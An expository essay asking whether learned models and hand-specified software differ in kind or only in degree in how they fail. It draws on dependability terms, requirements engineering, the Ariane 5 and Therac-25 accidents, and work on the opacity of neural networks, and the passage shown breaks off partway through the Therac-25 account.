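# Do learned models and specified software fail in different ways, or only to different degrees?

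## What is being compared, and what would make the difference one of kind?

People write the instructions for *specified software*, usually to meet a stated specification, and the computer carries them out. For a *learned model*, such as a neural network, people choose a general mathematical form and a training procedure, which then sets the numbers inside that form (the parameters, or weights) from data. A common view holds that specified software fails predictably and that learned models do not. Engineers have argued over versions of this view since at least the 1980s, when the doubts were about programs written by hand.

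### One task done both ways

Suppose a lender wants to turn away applicants whose debts are too large for their income. A programmer can write one line that divides monthly debt payments by monthly income and rejects the application if the result exceeds 0.40. Someone chose that threshold and wrote it into the program, and that line determines the program's behaviour on every applicant.

The lender could instead collect a few thousand past applications, along with its loan officers' decisions, and fit a classifier to them. The simplest kind computes a score from the debt ratio x, z = a + bx, and converts it into a probability of rejection, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It rejects when p is above one half. The training procedure, rather than a person, sets a and b, adjusting them so that the model gives high probability to the decisions the officers made. Suppose it ends with a = −8.4 and b = 20. Then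 p passes one half when z passes zero, at x = 0.42. This threshold is a little laxer than the lender's rule, perhaps because the officers approved some applicants who were just over its limit.

With a single input, the learned model is as easy to read as the written rule. Anyone who knows that the lender wanted a cutoff of 0.40 can predict that the model will misjudge applicants with a ratio above 0.40 and no higher than 0.42.

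Most classifiers that people worry about are far larger. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report on how to justify confidence in systems that contain machine learning, put the number of weights in a deep neural network at millions or even billions. They say people rely on such a network in the hope that if it works on the training examples, it will work on similar ones, though no strong method guarantees this. But hand-written programs can also be large. The lender could interview its officers and have a programmer encode three hundred of their rules of thumb, including the exceptions. Comparing the one-line rule with the deep network therefore varies two things at once, whether the program was written or learned and how large it is.

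### Words for going wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby take their terms from dependability engineering. A *failure* occurs when a system departs from its explicitly specified or implicitly expected behaviour. A *fault* is the cause, which may be a mistake in design or implementation or the failure of some component. An *error* is an incorrect value or configuration in the system's internal state, and it comes between the fault and the failure.

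Faults do not always lead to failures. Suppose the loan programmer forgot to count credit-card payments as debt. For one applicant, the program stores a ratio of 0.30 when the true ratio is 0.35. That is an error, but the applicant qualifies at either ratio, so the decision is right. For another, the program stores 0.38 when the true ratio is 0.45, and the same fault leads to a loan that the lender did not want to make.

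Learned models have faults and failures in the same sense. If the past applications include hardly any self-employed people, that gap is a fault, and it may lead to a failure in which the classifier rejects good self-employed applicants. Errors are harder to locate in a learned model. The stored ratio in the written program has a known correct value, but nobody has stated one for a unit deep inside a neural network, so nobody can tell whether that unit's value is wrong. Engineers can sometimes catch an error before it becomes a failure, but, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, only where well-defined requirements let them recognise the error state.

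A *requirement* is what the system should achieve in the world, and a *specification* defines how the program should behave to achieve it. The lender's requirement is roughly to lend to people who will repay, and its specification is to reject applicants with ratios above 0.40. A program can meet its specification and still fail the requirement. For example, it may reject a retired applicant with a small income and large savings, as specified, and the lender loses a good customer. In conventional assurance, engineers therefore have to show that the specification secures the requirement, given assumptions about the environment, and separately that the code meets the specification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these assumptions are often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the work.

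The pensioner's rejection would be a failure if measured against the user's requirements, the standard John Rushby used in his NASA report *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), but not if measured against the specification alone. Under the second standard, a learned model with no written specification could never fail. The definition of failure refers to expected behaviour to cover such cases.

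Bloomfield and Rushby use "system failures" to mean cases where parts that each meet their requirements interact in ways nobody anticipated. Their examples, some of which also involve a component fault, include Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They add that current learned models are unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures too.

### Four things one might predict

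People who call a failure predictable may mean different things. One is that we know *which inputs* will fail, as with the applicants between 0.40 and 0.42. The software engineer David Parnas thought the rule-based AI programs of his day lacked this kind of predictability. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), a set of essays on why nobody could trust the software for the planned American missile shield, he complained, "One never knows when the program will fail."

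We can also know how often a system will fail without knowing which case it will fail on next. Rushby defined reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time under specified circumstances. In his example, a text editor has a reliability of 0.97 over eight hours when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does. The program and its faults are the same, and only the operational profile (the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use) differs.

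Engineers can project such rates forward. In the reliability model that Rushby described as the most accurate then available, the rate of failure falls in a straight line as failures occur and people repair the faults behind them:

λ(μ) = λ₀(1 − μ/ν₀)

Here λ₀ is the initial failure rate, μ is the number of failures so far, and ν₀ is the total number expected. Rushby gave the example of a program that starts at 10 failures per hour of processor time and is expected to fail 100 times in total. After 50 failures, the formula gives a rate of 5 per hour. This forecast doesn't require reading the program, but it rests on strong assumptions, including that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. Rushby knew of no systematic failure data for AI programs and thought it rash to guess whether the formula would fit them.

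A third achievement is to know *what the failure will look like*. In one established form of hazard analysis, engineers go through a list of guidewords and ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI the list may need phrases such as "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". In the loan example, the written rule and the classifier can both only accept or reject, so their decisions can be wrong in the same ways. If the lender added a chatbot to explain refusals to applicants, nobody could list the possible wrong outputs so briefly. The range of possible outputs seems to matter at least as much as training does for knowing what a failure will look like.

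Lastly, whether a failure can be foreseen depends on who is trying to foresee it. The one-line rule is clear to its programmer but opaque to an applicant who never sees it. In this sense, a system is opaque to a particular person when that person cannot explain or foresee its behaviour from what they can inspect. Access to the code does not determine who predicts best, however. Parnas remarked that users of ordinary software "learn to expect errors" and are often told how to avoid the bugs until a better version arrives. These users can foresee some failures without having read any of the program.

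### Kind, degree, or some other line

Learned models and specified software differ in *kind* if one allows a way of foreseeing failures that has no counterpart in the other, however much effort people make. They differ only in *degree* if the same way of foreseeing failures is available for both but works better, or takes fewer resources, for one of them. A method that engineers could in principle apply to any program may support a difference in kind even if it takes too many resources for anyone to use, but it doesn't help engineers or users until someone uses it.

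A real difference between written and learned systems may also come from their size, the number of inputs, or whether anybody can define the task, rather than from how they were made. The one-line loan rule is easier to read than a deep network, but the two-parameter classifier is easier to read than a large hand-written rule base. Rushby mentions systems with over 5,000 rules that were already in use in 1988. A fair comparison has to hold these factors fixed as far as possible. If the difference disappears when the systems are the same size, then size was responsible for it.

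How well the task can be defined is the hardest of these to hold fixed, because people tend to use learned models for tasks they cannot write down, such as recognising a pedestrian. A learned pedestrian detector and a hand-written payroll program differ both in how they were made and in whether anybody could have said exactly what a correct output is.

### Forty years of the same argument

Parnas separated two meanings of artificial intelligence. AI-1 is a set of problems that people could previously solve only by applying human intelligence. AI-2 is a set of techniques in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers. A speech recogniser built on Bayesian statistics would be AI-1 but not AI-2. Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, the best of it free of heuristic rules, but he distrusted AI-2. He wrote that experts' rules turn out to be inconsistent,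 incomplete and inaccurate, and that programmers then add a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones do not handle. The usual result, he wrote, is a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". Everyone cited a program for configuring VAX computers as a success, but he had read one account that it had become a maintenance nightmare.

People wrote every rule in the programs Parnas called AI-2, so human authorship is not enough to make failures foreseeable. Parnas was almost as critical of conventional programs. He called programming "a trial and error craft" in which companies release software once the rate of discovering new errors has dropped to a level that managers accept, and he attributed part of the trouble to software's vast number of states and lack of continuity. He trusted AI-2 programs "even less" than badly structured conventional ones, which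 is a comparison of degree. He relied on long professional experience and gave no failure counts for either group.

Rushby adopted the distinction three years later, when NASA was interested in "intelligent cockpit aids" for airliners, and linked each half of it to a separate difficulty. AI programs address ill-defined problems, so they often lack clear requirements, and it is then unclear what counts as a failure. For example, a wrong diagnosis may look reasonable until somebody performs an autopsy or takes the engine apart. The programs also use heuristic search, so very similar inputs may produce very different outputs, and good results on test cases are weak evidence of how the program will perform on others.

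He then proposed sorting the differences between AI and conventional software into inherent ones, which demand new techniques, and accidental ones, which come from "culture, history and bias" and which engineers can deal with by adapting existing techniques. This is close to the distinction between kind and degree. He considered the main accidental difference to be AI developers' apparent lack of interest in requirements documents and systematic software engineering. He thought that even the problem of missing requirements could be partly solved, and described a system that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Although nobody could define the best loading plan, anybody could state that the aircraft must stay in aerodynamic trim throughout an unloading in flight, and a separate program could check each plan for that. In the terms used above, engineers could rule out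 one form of failure in advance without knowing on which inputs the planner would do badly.

When the debate returned in force, it was about models trained on data rather than hand-written rules. In *AI Is Not Software*, an essay for general readers, David Manheim (2024) argued that people should stop putting generative AI in the same category as programs. He wrote that software fails "in ways that are entirely determined by the human's instructions". Programmers can test each part against cases they specified beforehand and change the source code when something is wrong. A generative model has no list of requested and implemented features. Its developers test it on benchmarks, often ones designed for people, and change its behaviour by training it further or rewording the prompts.

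One commenter strongly objected that running a neural network is executing code, and that many ordinary bugs also come from interactions among inputs, code, data and hardware that no instruction determined, including a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The commenter added that programmers can write tests for a model if they fix its random seed and the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The commenter also rejected the picture of software as something specified, tested and repaired in an orderly way: "Badly written, buggy software is still software." Another commenter pointed out that credit scores have relied on statistical models since the 1950s, so classifiers like the lender's would predate most of the programs they are being contrasted with. Manheim answered that generative AI is not much like statistics either, and that each calls for its own intuitions.

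Half of this exchange is about a word, but David Manheim discussed failure more clearly in a follow-up essay, written with much help from Abram Demski. He granted there that he had misstated his case. He accepted the comparison, made by a reader who signs as gjm, that an AI system is software in roughly the way that a human being is chemistry, which is true but of little use for understanding what the person does. The same reader had likened AI to a monstrous spreadsheet, "but more so", and Manheim asked whether the "more so" was evolutionary or revolutionary. He chose revolutionary, because deep learning needs new concepts just as programming once needed concepts that circuit design could not supply. Even if he is right, this is not a difference in kind as defined above, because a field can need new concepts and still foresee its failures by old means, such as counting them. A commenter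 on the follow-up made the related point that early electronics, with valves that blew often, also seemed inscrutable to the people who had to find the fault.

Other writers for lay readers have argued for a difference in kind from everyday beliefs about bugs. They say that a bug in a program sits in particular lines, where a patient person can find it by reading, and that once repaired it stays repaired. The same input always gives the same output, and engineers can build to a specification agreed with the customer. The bad behaviour of a large model, in their account, comes from training data too vast for anyone to have read, and after retraining, engineers know only that the behaviour has gone for the prompts somebody tried. These are serious claims, and many engineers would recognise their own experience in them.

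Official descriptions of AI risks leave open whether they differ from traditional software risks in kind or only in degree. NIST, the American standards institute, titles an appendix of its AI risk management framework "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks", and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the framework as calling AI risks "in many ways unique". *AiSpecificRisk*, an entry in a machine-readable version of the framework, describes them as "new or increased". New risks would suggest a difference in kind, and increased risks a difference in degree.

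### Most systems are mixtures

A lender who installs a classifier will probably keep a few written rules alongside it, such as one that refuses applicants under eighteen. Rushby observed in 1988 that most of the code in an AI system is conventional, with input and output usually the largest part. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining learned and conventional components. For instance, a learned model may steer an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within its permitted airspace and a conventional guidance system takes over if it leaves.

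Failures are also harder to assign when a system mixes learned and specified parts. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its sensor systems had detected her for more than five seconds, but in that time their classifiers labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, while a priority scheme switched between the sensors' outputs. The tracking system never settled on a trajectory for her. Bloomfield and Rushby blame both the changing labels and the way the car combined them. One can ask whether anybody could have foreseen how the classifiers would fail, and ask the same about the priority scheme, but the question has no single answer for the whole car.

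## Does a written specification make failures predictable?

A specification determines which outputs are wrong before anyone runs the program. Under the lender's rule, an approval at a ratio of 0.43 is a failure, whatever else is true of the applicant. An engineer can then find the fault by working backwards through the program to the first stored value that differs from what it should be. Models that recognise cats or pedestrians seem to have nothing comparable. This is probably the most common reason people think that software fails predictably and learned models do not.

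### From the program to the world

Customers want something to happen in the world, while a program only receives and sends signals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering, worked out during the 1990s how the two connect. In Zave's account, the work matured into the framework of their *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the central relation as

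E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement and S is the specification. E describes what is true of the environment whatever the program does. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S alone. S may refer only to events and states that the machine shares with its environment, such as a signal on a wire, so that a programmer can build the machine from S alone.

Jackson's example is a lift. The program cannot observe where the car is, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor that comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so a program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. The 8-inch figure is part of E. If wear raises it to 12 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

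Each term of the relation can be false, as a second example makes clear. It comes, slightly simplified, from van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, an account of Jackson's work. A car has a handbrake that should come off when the driver wants to start, and only then. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants. It can read a signal for engine speed and set an output to the brake, and its specification is to set the output to "off" exactly when the signal reads "up". The requirement follows through a chain:

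driver wants to start ⇔ driver presses the accelerator ⇔ engine speed rises ⇔ signal reads "up" ⇔ output is "off" ⇔ brake comes off

The software controls only the link from signal to output. The other four links are assumptions about the driver and the car, and one of them is false, because engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts. On a hot day, the car could release its brake with nobody's foot on the pedal, even though the software was working as specified.

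The specification could be wrong instead. If an engineer wrote that the brake comes off whenever the engine is running, the requirement would not follow even if all four assumptions held. The requirement could also be wrong, since a driver may want to start while a passenger is still climbing out. A programmer might also reverse a comparison, so that the code does not meet the specification.

Checking the code against the specification reveals only the reversed comparison. To find the other mistakes, engineers have to question the assumptions and the requirement. Van Lamsweerde describes a procedure in which they negate each assumption and look for conditions that would make the negation true. Engineers can find the air conditioning problem this way, but only if somebody has written down the assumption it violates. He suggests that an Airbus A320 incident on a wet runway in Warsaw may have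 come from an unstated assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. That assumption fails when an aircraft aquaplanes, because it moves without its wheels turning.

### What makes an image a cat

Applying the same relation to an image classifier clarifies the argument for a difference in kind. The classifier should label a picture "cat" if and only if the picture shows a cat. That requirement is easy to state, but the classifier shares only pixel values with its environment, about 150,000 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A specification in Jackson's sense would have to define which combinations of those values show a cat, without using the word "cat". Nobody has written such a definition. People label example pictures instead, which fixes the right output only for those pictures.

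*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing obstacle detectors for trains and cars, describes a network that labels a cat as a dog. A tester who finds this mistake cannot trace it to a particular place in the code, because nobody knows what the network's individual parameters mean. The mistake also does not show that the network is defective, since everyone expected it to get some pictures wrong.

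Training examples also don't fully determine the model. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The resulting models scored almost alike on held-out test pictures, but their scores spread apart when the researchers altered the pictures, for example by pixelating them or changing the contrast. Scores also diverged among models that graded eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the test set but differ elsewhere. The same logic applies to newer models, because a finite set of examples is compatible with many functions and the test set cannot show which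 one the developer has.

Written specifications have gaps too. The lender's rule does not cover an applicant with no income. One programmer's code might crash when it divides by zero, while another's might skip the check and approve the loan, and both would have followed the specification. An engineer reading a page of rules can notice that zero is missing, but it is much harder to notice that none of a million photographs came from a certain camera. The gaps are of the same kind, but the one in the rules is easier to find, which is a difference in degree. However, a written rule also lets an engineer deduce the right output for an input that it covers but nobody has tried, which examples do not seem to allow.

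### Requirements for components that learn

Engineers who need to state requirements for a learned component have mostly turned to weaker statements. One is a rate. In Wiesbrock's example, a supplier promises that a classifier of cats and dogs will be right 90% of the time in Germany. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the figure in use would be

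(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%

and the supplier has kept the promise. The two testers disagreed because nobody had stated the mix of animals. A usable requirement of this sort therefore needs a description of the inputs and how often each occurs, and Wiesbrock's report is mainly a method for writing one.

His claim that the need for representative tests is "genuinely new" with learned systems seems too strong. In Rushby's 1988 example, a text editor already had one reliability for a secretary and another for a hacker. It is new, however, that the rate may be the only requirement available for the component's main function.

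Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply the Zave and Jackson relation to a simulated car in which a learned detector looks for pedestrians and an ordinary program applies the brakes. They accept that nobody can specify the detector completely in advance, so they search for counterexamples, which are situations where the car as built violates the requirement. Their program generates scenes in a driving simulator by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some bad weather, for some people crossing from left to right, and for some children, who appear small in the image.

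The researchers then count a missed child in ordinary conditions as a failure of the system, and the developers may respond with new data, a different threshold or a change to the braking logic. A failure in extreme fog suggests instead that nobody had stated the conditions in which the car was supposed to work. The developers can then explicitly exclude fog. R then follows from E and S again, but the exclusion doesn't protect a pedestrian if somebody drives the car in fog anyway.

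The method gives more information than a failure rate, because it describes a group of inputs on which failures are likely, such as "small pedestrians, crossing from the left". Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the search is complete. It covers only the features included in the scene-generation grammar, and their reported experiments left out some that the accompanying software can represent, such as pets and running. The lift engineer also has to think of the right features, but can deduce the outcome once they are written down, whereas Bennaceur and colleagues have to run the simulator to find it.

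### Ariane 5

Specified software should do best where engineers have plenty of money, detailed documents and strong reasons to avoid failure. The engineers of the first Ariane 5 rocket had all three. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs how this happened.

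The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement. Their hardware and software were identical, and one was on standby in case the other failed. The design, particularly the software, came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One module aligned the unit's sensors before launch and had no use after lift-off. But on Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that they could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation, so it did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

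The module calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the value became too large. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and reasoned that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of this variable on Ariane 4's flight path.

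The specification then made the overflow fatal, because it required the unit to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any exception. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, for which switching to the standby unit makes sense. But the standby unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

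The board wrote that the unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so E in the relation still described the old rocket's flight. The board blamed errors in both the specification and the design, so the unprotected conversion was itself a fault. But comparing the code with the specification would not have shown a reviewer that the value could grow so large.

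Engineers could have foreseen the failure in detail. They could have calculated from the trajectory data when the value would overflow, and the board later reproduced the whole sequence by simulating the actual trajectory. The board also found that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem. The project team had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified.

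The board needed only five weeks to trace the explosion to one conversion. Nobody can trace the mislabelling of Wiesbrock's cat in the same way. However, the investigators succeeded mostly because they could read the code and had recovered memory from the wreckage. The specification helped less, since both units had shut down as it required.

### How often the specification is at fault

Ariane 5 is a famous case and may not be typical. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), the computer scientist Robyn Lutz studied the software errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. The most common source of these errors was the requirements. Her sample probably overstates the requirements' share, because programmers will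 have caught many simple coding mistakes in earlier tests. But it is still relevant here because it consists of dangerous errors that earlier checks had missed.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice in the trade press, gives the primary causes:

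| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) attributes three times as many incidents to inadequate specification (15 of 34, or 44%) as to design and implementation (five, or 15%). Reclassifying one incident would change a share by about three percentage points, too little to close that gap. The incidents concern whole control systems rather than software alone, and the analysis is unchanged from the 1995 edition, although HSE maintained that the lessons still applied.

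Both studies suggest that, in critical systems, much of the danger comes from mistakes that checking code against a specification will not find, but neither shows that most software failures come from specifications. Ordinary bugs are also common, and Jackson attributes the accidents with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to relatively straightforward programming errors. More effort before launch may not remove the mistakes that such checking misses. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers on spacecraft and similar systems keep discovering requirements after deployment.

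Security certification is a recent comparison, because vendors must write down their claims and pay a laboratory to test them. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a review of evaluations under the international Common Criteria standard, describes products that passed and then failed in use. Attackers defeated one certified device for entering PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a communication line inside. Patel also explains that a vendor can leave a function such as authentication to the customer's own systems, which turns it into an assumption that the laboratory does not test. This moves part of the problem from S to E, which the certificate does not cover. Patel worked at one laboratory and makes no claim about how often such failures occur.

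### Programs without an oracle, and models with partial specifications

Even a complete specification is of limited help if nobody can tell whether an output satisfies it. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker discussed programs that lack a test oracle, a practical way to decide whether an answer is right. People often wrote such programs because they did not know the answer. A program that computes the airflow over an unbuilt wing may have an exact specification in the form of equations. But if it reports a lift of 41,300 newtons and the correct figure is 40,900, the tester has no obvious way of knowing. A negative figure would look wrong, but that check catches only gross errors. Testers can also write a second program independently and compare the results, which helps unless both programs contain the same mistake.

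The cat classifier, by contrast, has no specification, but almost anyone who looks at the picture can tell whether the label is right. A tester can therefore judge whether a particular output is a failure more easily for the classifier than for the airflow program. The difficulty is telling whether the classifier is right about pictures that nobody has looked at.

Testers can reduce that problem with partial specifications, which constrain a model's behaviour without fixing every output. For example, a picture labelled "cat" should keep that label when the tester flips it left to right. If the label changes, the tester knows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, even without looking at the picture. This technique, metamorphic testing, came from work on programs without oracles, and Wiesbrock notes that people now commonly use it on learned systems. Rushby's army loading planner had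 another kind of partial specification, which required every plan to keep the aircraft in trim. Some learned models have partial specifications precise enough for formal proof.

Other requirements for a learned component do not depend on what its output means. The detector in a braking system must respond within a set time and fit in a set amount of memory, and engineers can specify and test both as they would for any program. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, and reduces them to 30 that developers can test on the learned component itself.

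They also asked practitioners which properties they test or should test, and received 22 complete responses. Of the 128 answers, about 19% were accuracy or closely related measures and about 6% were latency, while most properties came up only once or twice. The group was small and invited, and people answer an open question with what they think of first rather than everything they do. Lewis and colleagues add that model developers often never receive the requirements of the system their model will join, sometimes because they work in another team or company. This part of the missing specification is what Rushby called an accidental difference, and organisations could correct it without advances in machine learning.

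### Whether the task can be defined

Programmers rarely start with tasks that are already well defined. Jackson gives the example of airline software, where even the word "flight" is hard to define. A cancelled flight may or may not count as one, and two planes may share a busy shuttle service. He therefore avoids using "flight" as a basic term and starts from take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably. He defines a trip as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. Programmers can work with trips, but a trip is not always the same thing as the flight a passenger books.

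Specified software often becomes predictable in this way, by replacing what people want with something narrower that they can define. One example is the lender's debt ratio, which makes some failures easy to recognise but creates others, such as the pensioner's rejection. Jackson describes another example, from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators needed to know whether a valve was shut, but the indicator showed whether the electromagnet that moved the valve had current, and it showed "shut" while the valve was open.

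Nobody has found an acceptable replacement for recognising cats or pedestrians. A programmer who wrote rules for recognising cats by hand would have no specification to check them against either, so the way the system was made does not explain the problem. Parnas's complaint about programs built from experts' rules of thumb was largely about this. People also sometimes train a model on a task that they can define completely. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for example, neural networks stand in for a large table. The lender could do the same by labelling the training examples with its own rule, which would then be a complete specification to check the model against.

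For any given task, then, a specification is available for both kinds of system or for neither. The difference in kind is between tasks, and depends on whether anyone can state the right output in terms of the input. In practice, specified software mostly handles tasks where somebody can, and learned models mostly handle the rest, so someone who relies on a learned model should expect to have a failure rate and some partial specifications, but seldom a complete one.

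## Can people read the logic, and do they?

The Ariane investigators traced an explosion to one conversion mostly because they could read the program. Many people mean something like this when they say that software fails predictably. They say an engineer can read a program and see why it will do what it does, while a neural network contains only numbers. Even if that is true, it helps engineers foresee failures only if someone reads the program carefully enough.

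### What a reader may lack

Someone who wants to foresee a system's failures by reading it may not have access to it. A hospital that buys a machine usually gets a program it can run but not the source code, and a company can keep a model's weights secret just as easily. People with access may lack the skill or the time, and even those with all three may find nothing in the system that a person would recognise as a reason.

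In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and focuses on the kind that troubles even skilled creators and users. For machine learning, she quotes Jenna Burrell, who attributed this opacity to a mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The philosopher Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" for both a property of the system and the situation of the person facing it. Secrecy and lack of training belong to the person's situation, and they can affect written programs and learned models alike. If the two differ in whether people can read them, it must be because only one has a meaning that a person can find.

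Source code has such a meaning by design. The lender's rule might read `if monthly_debt / monthly_income > 0.40: reject`. The words "debt" and "income" are there for other programmers, and the program would run the same with different names. A reader can see from them what each quantity is supposed to be, and so can notice that `monthly_debt` leaves out credit cards.

Weights come without such labels. Suppose the lender's classifier, which computed z = −8.4 + 20x from the debt ratio x, had an extra layer in the middle. It might first compute

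h₁ = 2x + 1 and h₂ = x − 3

and then the score z = 7h₁ + 6h₂ + 2.6. Multiplying this out gives −8.4 + 20x, so the model makes exactly the same decisions as before. But neither of the original numbers appears in it any more, and nobody could say what h₂ stands for. Countless other sets of seven numbers would do equally well. School algebra is enough to undo this example. In a real network, the layers don't multiply out so neatly, because each one also bends its result, for instance by replacing negative values with zero, and there may be billions of weights.

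### Following the steps without seeing the point

Anyone who has the weights can still follow every step. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if we slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that for a long enough program this would take more than a lifetime. If a network uses each of its billion weights once per input, a person doing one multiplication a second would need almost 32 years to process a single input.

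Creel distinguishes knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. She argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Given enough time, a person could trace how every unit in a small network responds to a new picture and predict the label, but would still not know why the network sorts pictures as it does or how much each unit contributed to the result.

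Written programs can become opaque in the same way. Creel draws on work by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg about climate models, which scientists build by joining separate models of the oceans, ice, clouds and so on. When the parts don't fit together, programmers add local fixes, known as kludges, that make the combined model run but have no basis in climate theory. After enough kludges, a reader can understand any given line and still be unable to say what algorithm the program follows. The kludges may even have changed the algorithm. Parnas made much the same complaint about programs built from experts' rules of thumb.

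People do not always find the faults in code they can read. Creel also describes how cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results disagreed, and only after comparing them did the scientists know where to look in the code. They found coding errors, including errors in numerical integration that the field had not known about, even though many specialists had relied on these packages.

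Some failures can't be found in the code. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the score counts previous arrests, and police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the score inherits the bias. To detect it, a reader would have to know how the police records came about. This holds whether a programmer wrote the scoring formula or a training procedure fitted it.

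Engineers may even find it easier to reconstruct a single run of a learned model than one of a conventional program. An engineer who has kept the weights, the input and any random seed can usually repeat a network's calculation and inspect every value in it. Conventional programs that react to people and machinery in real time are often much harder to replay.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated them, so we have only partial information about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed the software.

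The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam and spread it with magnets. For X-rays, it used a beam current about a hundred times greater and put a metal target and a filter in its path. These parts sat on a turntable, and a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position could kill the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL relied mainly on software to prevent it on the Therac-25.

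One person wrote that software over several years in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, and apparently left very little documentation. Several tasks ran at the same time and communicated through shared variables, and nothing reliably stopped one task from changing a variable while another was using it.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did after such stops. The patient had in fact received a huge overdose, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the first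 accident, the same thing happened to another patient at the clinic, and he died within a month.

Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description. The program stored the operator's choice in two bytes:

- One task used the low byte to move the turntable.
- A routine called Datent used the high byte to look up the settings for the beam. It then called another routine, Magnet, to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.

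The operator might edit the prescription during those eight seconds, so the program was supposed to keep checking for edits. The check was in a delay routine, Ptime, which Magnet called several times because there were several magnets. Ptime checked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it turned the flag off at the end of its first run, so later runs didn't detect edits. If the operator changed X-rays to electrons and got back to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position and the screen showed the corrected prescription, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

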